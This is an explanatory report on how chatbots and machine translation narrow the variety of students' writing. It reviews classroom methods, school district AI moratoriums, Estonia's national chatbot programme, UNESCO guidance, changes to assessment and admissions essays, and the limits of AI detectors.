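Teachers can set questions that require material the chatbot doesn't have, such as details about a street near the school, last week's class debate or a student's own family. Bruce Maxwell, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, noticed the same phrases in exam answers from students scattered around the country. According to KQED, he responded by replacing online exams with presentations and video tutorials that students make for one another. There is no measurement of whether the presentations differ from one another more than the exam answers did.

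A personal topic isn't enough by itself to keep answers varied. All four topics in the metaphor experiment were personal, and GPT-4o's ideas still made the answers more alike. Everyone has sat through a different boring class, but a chatbot that has no details about those classes can offer everyone the same comparison. The question has to require details, such as what the teacher was explaining and who fell asleep. The experiment had no impersonal topics, so it is unclear whether personal ones reduce the narrowing.

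The evidence for letting students choose the problem is more encouraging. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a model received 100 product ideas by students and had to solve the same problems in different ways. Its ideas were more varied than those from any other AI strategy, though less varied than the ideas people had without AI. Much of the variety apparently came from the choice of problem, even when the model did everything else. An essay assignment can give students a similar choice by having each of them find a dispute to write about.

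### Machine translation literacy

The main proposal for translation tools is to teach students to use them critically. Machine translation literacy means knowing roughly how the tools work, deciding whether a tool suits the task, preparing a text so that it translates well (pre-editing), and correcting the result (post-editing).

Cotelli Kureth and Summers (2023), in *Tackling the elephant in the language classroom*, tested how little teaching would be enough. In spring 2022, 17 language classes at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland, with about 237 students, had a 20- to 25-minute session. The presenters advised students to enter whole sentences, because the translation tool needs context, and to look up single words in a dictionary. They also taught students to remove idioms and ambiguous words before translating, to consider privacy and quality before pasting anything in, and to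 learn new vocabulary from the output.

At the end of term, 105 students filled in a survey. A third said the session had changed how they used the tools, and nearly half said it hadn't. Yet 84% said they edited texts before translating them, compared with 23% in an earlier survey of staff and students in all subjects at Swiss universities. Nobody had surveyed the Neuchâtel students before their session, so they may already have been more likely to edit texts before translating them.

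Some of their answers also conflict. In one question, only 20% said they used the tools for single words or phrases, but in another, 43% said they used them for single words. The university had no guidelines on machine translation, but 46% believed it did, probably because they had mistaken the session for guidelines.

Cotelli Kureth and Summers didn't measure variety, and some of the advice could reduce it. A student who removes her idioms before translating gets a more accurate translation, but the text she starts with is plainer and probably closer to her classmates'.

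A Swiss course for 13- and 14-year-olds included advice better suited to keeping writing varied. In *Machine translation literacy in the lower secondary classroom*, Raaflaub and Reber (2025) followed six English classes through six weeks of training with DeepL. The pupils learned to click on a word to see alternatives instead of accepting the first translation, and to choose only words they really understood. Of the 90 pupils surveyed afterwards, 40 named this among the most helpful strategies, more than named any other. Some said their texts had become more varied, but Raaflaub and Reber didn't compare the texts.

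Training in post-editing has been tested more rigorously. In *Training in machine translation post-editing for foreign language students*, Zhang and Torres-Hostench (2022) found that trained students corrected more mistakes in less time than a control group. However, a mistake usually has an accepted correction, so better editing could make translations more alike.

*Fostering transparency* (Cotelli Kureth, Paliot and Zink, 2025) describes a more recent trial that also covered chatbots. Students at two Swiss universities could use any tool as long as they highlighted its output: yellow for dictionaries, green for translation tools, blue for chatbots and pink for writing assistants. Many also had to describe how they had written the text. In an anonymous survey, 27 of 70 admitted that they hadn't always been open about their tools. The colours could help a teacher see whether similar passages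 in a class's essays came mostly from chatbots, but the trial didn't examine similarity.

*Reconceptualizing the Role of the University Language Teacher* (Tutton and Cohen, 2025) proposes keeping class time for live conversation and teaching students to use the tools outside class. It is an essay and does not report a trial of this approach.

Second-language writers could also work out their ideas in their own language and translate them into English at the end. In the metaphor experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers with access to GPT-4o chose to use it in their own language. Their metaphors were the most varied (0.421, where lower means more varied), but those of non-native speakers who used it in English were almost as varied (0.427). Because the difference was small and people chose the language themselves, the idea is promising but has very little evidence so far.

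### Who benefits, and when originality becomes a template

Elaborate methods may mainly help students who are already confident. If a teacher suggests a prompt such as "act as a sceptical councillor, ask one question at a time and never propose wording", a strong writer will adapt it, but a weak one may paste it in and not know what to do with the chatbot's questions. Maier and colleagues think their ordinary chatbot failed to improve ideas partly because using it well takes experience with prompts.

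The extra steps can also be hard. In the colour-coding trial, only four of the seven students in the least advanced class handed in an account of their writing, while all nine in the next class up did. Similarly, in the metaphor experiment, help with explanations alone raised creativity ratings for native speakers but not for non-native speakers, who therefore had little to gain from using GPT-4o in the way that protected their ideas. A teacher can reduce the problem by putting the steps in a worksheet or in the tool, so that students don't have to come up with the prompt themselves.

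Another difficulty is that asking for original ideas can still produce similar ones. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, more eccentric prompts pushed a model's ideas further from people's, but the ideas still formed clusters. Students' ideas can also cluster without a chatbot. If a teacher reads out an essay about a bus driver's working day as a model of originality, eight students may write about bus drivers the following year.

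### One assignment in two versions

The two versions of the car-ban essay assignment below show how the methods can be combined. The first is likely to produce similar essays, and the second is meant to prevent this.

| Stage | Likely to produce sameness | Designed against it | Evidence that the change helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Should cities ban cars from their centres? Discuss both sides." | "Choose a street you use. What should the council do about cars there, and who could reasonably object?" | Indirect, from product ideas |
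| First ideas | Students may ask a chatbot | Each student writes a position and two reasons on paper, in class | The best available, but from metaphors |
| Class reading | None | The class marks what recurs in ten chatbot essays on the general question | None |
| Research | A chatbot's summary | A conversation with someone who uses the street | None |
| Feedback | "Improve my essay" | The chatbot asks questions and raises one objection, and the student makes the changes | Mixed |
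| Translation | The first version the tool gives | Students plan in their strongest language and check alternatives for important words | Exploratory results and pupils' own reports |
| Handing in | The essay | The essay, the first notes and colour-coded tool output | None for variety |

Students write the paper notes before turning to the chatbot essays so that they don't start from the usual points. Suppose Marta chooses the road outside a hospital and writes that the council should close it because patients need quiet. A porter then tells her his shift ends after the last bus. The chatbot asks whether her reason applies at midnight, and she decides it does, so the council would have to run a later bus before closing the road. With the first version, she might have received a paragraph on "improving public transport" without meeting the porter. She may still get that paragraph if she asks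 the chatbot for a rewrite at the end.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and a careless test would overstate how much it varies students' work. Thirty essays about thirty streets will have different names and details, so their embeddings will probably be further apart even if every student concludes that the council should close the road but exempt residents. A fair test would have some students do each version without a chatbot, and would compare the students' arguments after removing the street names.

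## School, university and government policies

Most policies on chatbots in education aim to prevent cheating, protect learning or keep children safe. Few mention that students' work might become more alike, so their effects on variety are mostly unintended.

### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium for students from its classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (about age 13). The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of those in the city's public schools, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots of five AI tools.

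The city's reasons are about learning and child development. New York City Public Schools argues in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that generative AI can get in the way of human interaction and make it easier for students to "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". Mayor Zohran Mamdani said at a press conference that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, 2026). The schools chancellor also wants to protect children's creativity, which is the concern closest to homogenisation, although children can think hard and be creative and still arrive at the same ideas as their classmates.

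The Los Angeles moratorium covers students of all ages, and the reported reasons for it don't include homogenisation. According to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026), filtering software now blocks AI tools for an estimated 378,000 students on the district's laptops and tablets, and on any device where they sign in with a district account. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction applies for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews safeguards and the use of AI in teaching.

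Both policies should keep most chatbot text out of work that students do in class. But a student in Los Angeles can still use a chatbot at home on her own phone. Teachers in both cities can also plan lessons with AI. Teaching materials written by models are more alike than those written by people, so students may all get the same kinds of exercise. New York reasonably lets English learners keep the tools they need, so its moratorium may do little about similar wording in translated work.

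The AI moratoriums in America's two largest school districts may not last. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but their leaders softened their stance within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Blocking AI is also harder now that companies build it into so many other products (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*).

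In November 2026 Google announced that schools could have Search with AI features or not at all (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Los Angeles had reportedly been using another company's app to block the AI summaries that appear above search results. Kelly Gonez, a member of its school board, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". The change was planned for January, according to LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*. A class researching car bans would then start with an AI summary even if nobody opened a chatbot. Ordinary search also shows nearly everyone the same pages first, but students can at least click on different ones.

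### Estonia's official chatbot

Estonia has put a chatbot into its upper secondary schools through a national programme called AI Leap. About 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 are taking part, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Their app runs on ChatGPT Edu, which the education ministry, Estonian researchers and OpenAI have adapted for local schools. Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, describes plans to add another 38,000 students in 2026, including vocational school students.

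The programme aims to improve learning. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial with roughly 20,000 students and calls for evidence on how AI affects learning, confidence and opportunity. It doesn't list variety in students' writing or thinking, although a trial of this size could measure it.

OpenAI also reports that the app's prompts reflect Estonian teaching and culture. If they work, a student who asks for help with an essay on a festival might get Midsummer bonfires instead of Thanksgiving, and Estonian essays would stay different from American ones. But every student in the country would be using the same model and instructions, so students in the same class could still all write about bonfires.

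The app may not have much influence yet. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report, gives an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents and no results on learning so far. Students who dislike the app and go back to an ordinary chatbot won't get the Estonian prompts.

### UNESCO's guidance

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, treats sameness as a problem in its own right. In its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023), Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes warn that models tend to repeat what is common in their training data, including mainstream beliefs. They think this could make it harder for people to develop diverse opinions and ways of expressing them. Communities with little presence online would lose most, because models have the least writing from them to learn from.

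Miao and Holmes recommend that governments protect linguistic and cultural diversity when they introduce these tools widely, partly by requiring developers to train models on more languages, especially local and Indigenous ones. They also want students to learn that chatbots usually repeat standard opinions, to criticise their answers, and to have enough chances to experiment and observe the real world themselves.

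The advice to students is sound and resembles the classroom methods that start from students' own material. The advice on training data could achieve less than hoped, because much of the narrowing happens in post-training. A developer could add a million pages of Yoruba and then tune the model to give every Yoruba speaker the same well-liked answer. The guidance is also not binding, and a ministry that wanted to follow it would have to devise its own way to measure plural opinions.

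National and state policies can be much narrower. The California Department of Education offers school boards a model policy that lists academic integrity, privacy, equity and well-being as the things AI might undermine. Its first principle covers plagiarism, disclosure and citation. A student could follow that principle by crediting the chatbot for every suggestion and still hand in the same arguments as their classmates.

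### Supervised writing

Universities have changed their assessments mainly to establish what students can do themselves. The University of Sydney, for example, now divides assessments into secure ones, which staff supervise, and open ones, in which students may use AI. This is meant to ensure that a degree reflects what its holder has learned.

Supervised writing keeps chatbot wording out of an essay but is less reliable at keeping out chatbot ideas. Students who know the question in advance can ask a chatbot for an outline at home and memorise it. British students already use AI more for explanations and ideas than for drafting, so many would hardly have to change their habits to do this.

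Timed writing also encourages formulas. A student with 40 minutes and no notes has good reason to use an introduction, three points and a conclusion, because that structure lets her start writing at once. The SAT included a compulsory 25-minute essay from 2005 to 2016. Soon after it began, Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that he could predict most of the scores on published sample essays from their length alone. Markers with a couple of minutes per essay probably reward features they can see quickly, and students learn to supply them.

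A school that replaces coursework with timed essays may find that the essays are alike in a different way. It could reduce this risk by allowing more time and letting students bring a page of handwritten notes on a case they have chosen and researched themselves. Marking schemes can also make essays alike. If a scheme gives two points for a counterargument, nearly every student will include one, and in an essay on car bans it will often be about ambulances.

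### Oral examinations and records of drafts

An oral examination can bring out differences between students that essays hide. If a student defends a car ban with the usual point about air quality, the examiner can ask whether they would still support it if every car were electric, and thirty students will probably not all answer alike. This works only if the examiner is free to follow up. Many schools would want to ask everyone the same questions to be fair, and students would soon rehearse the same replies. Some second-language students also find speaking harder than writing and may fall back on safe phrases.

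Universities with large classes may be tempted to have AI examine students. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, tried this with 36 students and described the results in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2025). He told a voice agent to pick one of the course's cases at random for each student, and it picked the property company Zillow 88% of the time. A random number generator would fix this, but the agent's follow-up questions might be just as predictable.

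Some teachers ask for records of drafts instead, such as early notes, a document's editing history or a log of conversations with a chatbot. They usually want evidence of authorship, but a record can also protect variety if the teacher reads it for ideas. Leila's teacher could see that her father appeared in the second draft but not the third, and ask her why. But few teachers have time to read thirty editing histories, and students can produce a convincing history by retyping a chatbot's text. If a school gives marks for a written reflection on the process, a chatbot can write that too, and the reflections may end up more alike than the essays.

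### Changing or dropping the admissions essay

Admissions officers have begun to rely less on essays, which have become less distinct since ChatGPT's release. Duke University stopped giving essays numerical scores in 2024, though its staff still read them. Christoph Guttentag, its dean of undergraduate admissions, said the university could no longer assume an essay reflected the applicant's own writing ability, because of AI and paid consultants. The concern is again authorship, but the change might also help variety, since applicants gain less from polishing their sentences when essays aren't scored.

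In Britain, the admissions service UCAS replaced the free-form personal statement with three questions for students starting in 2026. They ask why applicants want to study the subject, how their studies have prepared them, and what else they have done to prepare. UCAS made the change mainly to help applicants who get little support with their statements. The new statements will be more alike in structure but may not be more alike in content, because the questions direct applicants towards particular things they have done, and a chatbot won't have these details unless the applicant provides them.

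Dropping the admissions essay would end the problem of essays becoming alike, but it would also remove one of the few places where applicants can differ. A university that sees only grades can't distinguish an applicant whose grandmother ran a bakery from the hundreds of others with the same marks.

### Why detectors are a poor remedy

An AI detector estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text, using clues such as how predictable each word is. It scores one text at a time, so it can't measure how similar a class's essays are. Thirty students should all pass if they write the same five-paragraph essay by hand, or if they get their three reasons from a chatbot and then write every sentence themselves. A student whose argument is unlike anyone else's might fail because she had a chatbot tidy her grammar.

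Detectors can also push students towards chatbot prose by wrongly flagging their own writing. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for second-language speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Second-language writers tend to use common words in common orders, which makes their text predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT replace the TOEFL writers' vocabulary with more native-sounding words, the error rate fell to about 12%, which gives such students a reason to have a chatbot rewrite their essays.

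The 61% figure no longer describes detectors in general. Researchers at ETS, which runs the TOEFL, trained their own detectors on essays from an American graduate admissions test and reported in 2024 that they found no bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, tested it in 2023 and reported error rates of 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for others on texts of at least 300 words. Both organisations were testing their own products, and ETS had the advantage of training its detectors on the same kind of essay it used to test them.

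Even small error rates in AI detectors lead to many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that, at a 1% error rate, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted the year before.

### What buyers could ask of developers

Schools can try to influence the tools as well as the students. New York City's school district reviews software for privacy and security before schools can use it, and plans to add checks for algorithmic bias, effects on equity and effectiveness in teaching. It could also ask developers to report how varied a tool's output is.

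A district could take a question that fifty students answered before 2022 and put it to a tool in fifty separate conversations. Teachers should then count the different reasons in each set of answers, not the different words. If the students gave 22 reasons and the tool gave 7, the district could publish the tool's result, compare it with those of other products and ask the developer to improve it. For a tool that only asks questions or gives hints, the district would have to compare the essays of students who had used it with those of students who hadn't.

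Another demand is support for smaller languages. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an openly available model trained on more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of its training data in languages other than English. Models like this could let more students work in their own language instead of writing in English or relying on translation. That would help keep these languages in serious use, but students in the same class could still get similar suggestions.

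Buying more than one model would probably add little variety, because models from different companies give very similar answers. Estonia gave its teachers both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Apolitical reports that 71% had activated their accounts by March 2026, but a class split between the two might see little difference. Several products may also run on the same model, so New York's five pilots aren't necessarily five independent sources of ideas.

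A second chatbot supplier would give school districts more bargaining power. Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Gemini is the only chatbot open to school students of all ages, and that it now appears in Google Classroom, which more than 150 million students and teachers use. A district that depends on Google for email, search and homework is in a weak position to demand more varied output from Gemini.

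Districts may get more variety by buying tools that teachers can change. New York chose some of its pilots partly because they help teachers build AI tools for their own students. One teacher could build a tool that asks students about their own streets, while another could build one that argues against whatever position a student takes. Even if both tools used the same model, the two classes would at least start from different prompts.
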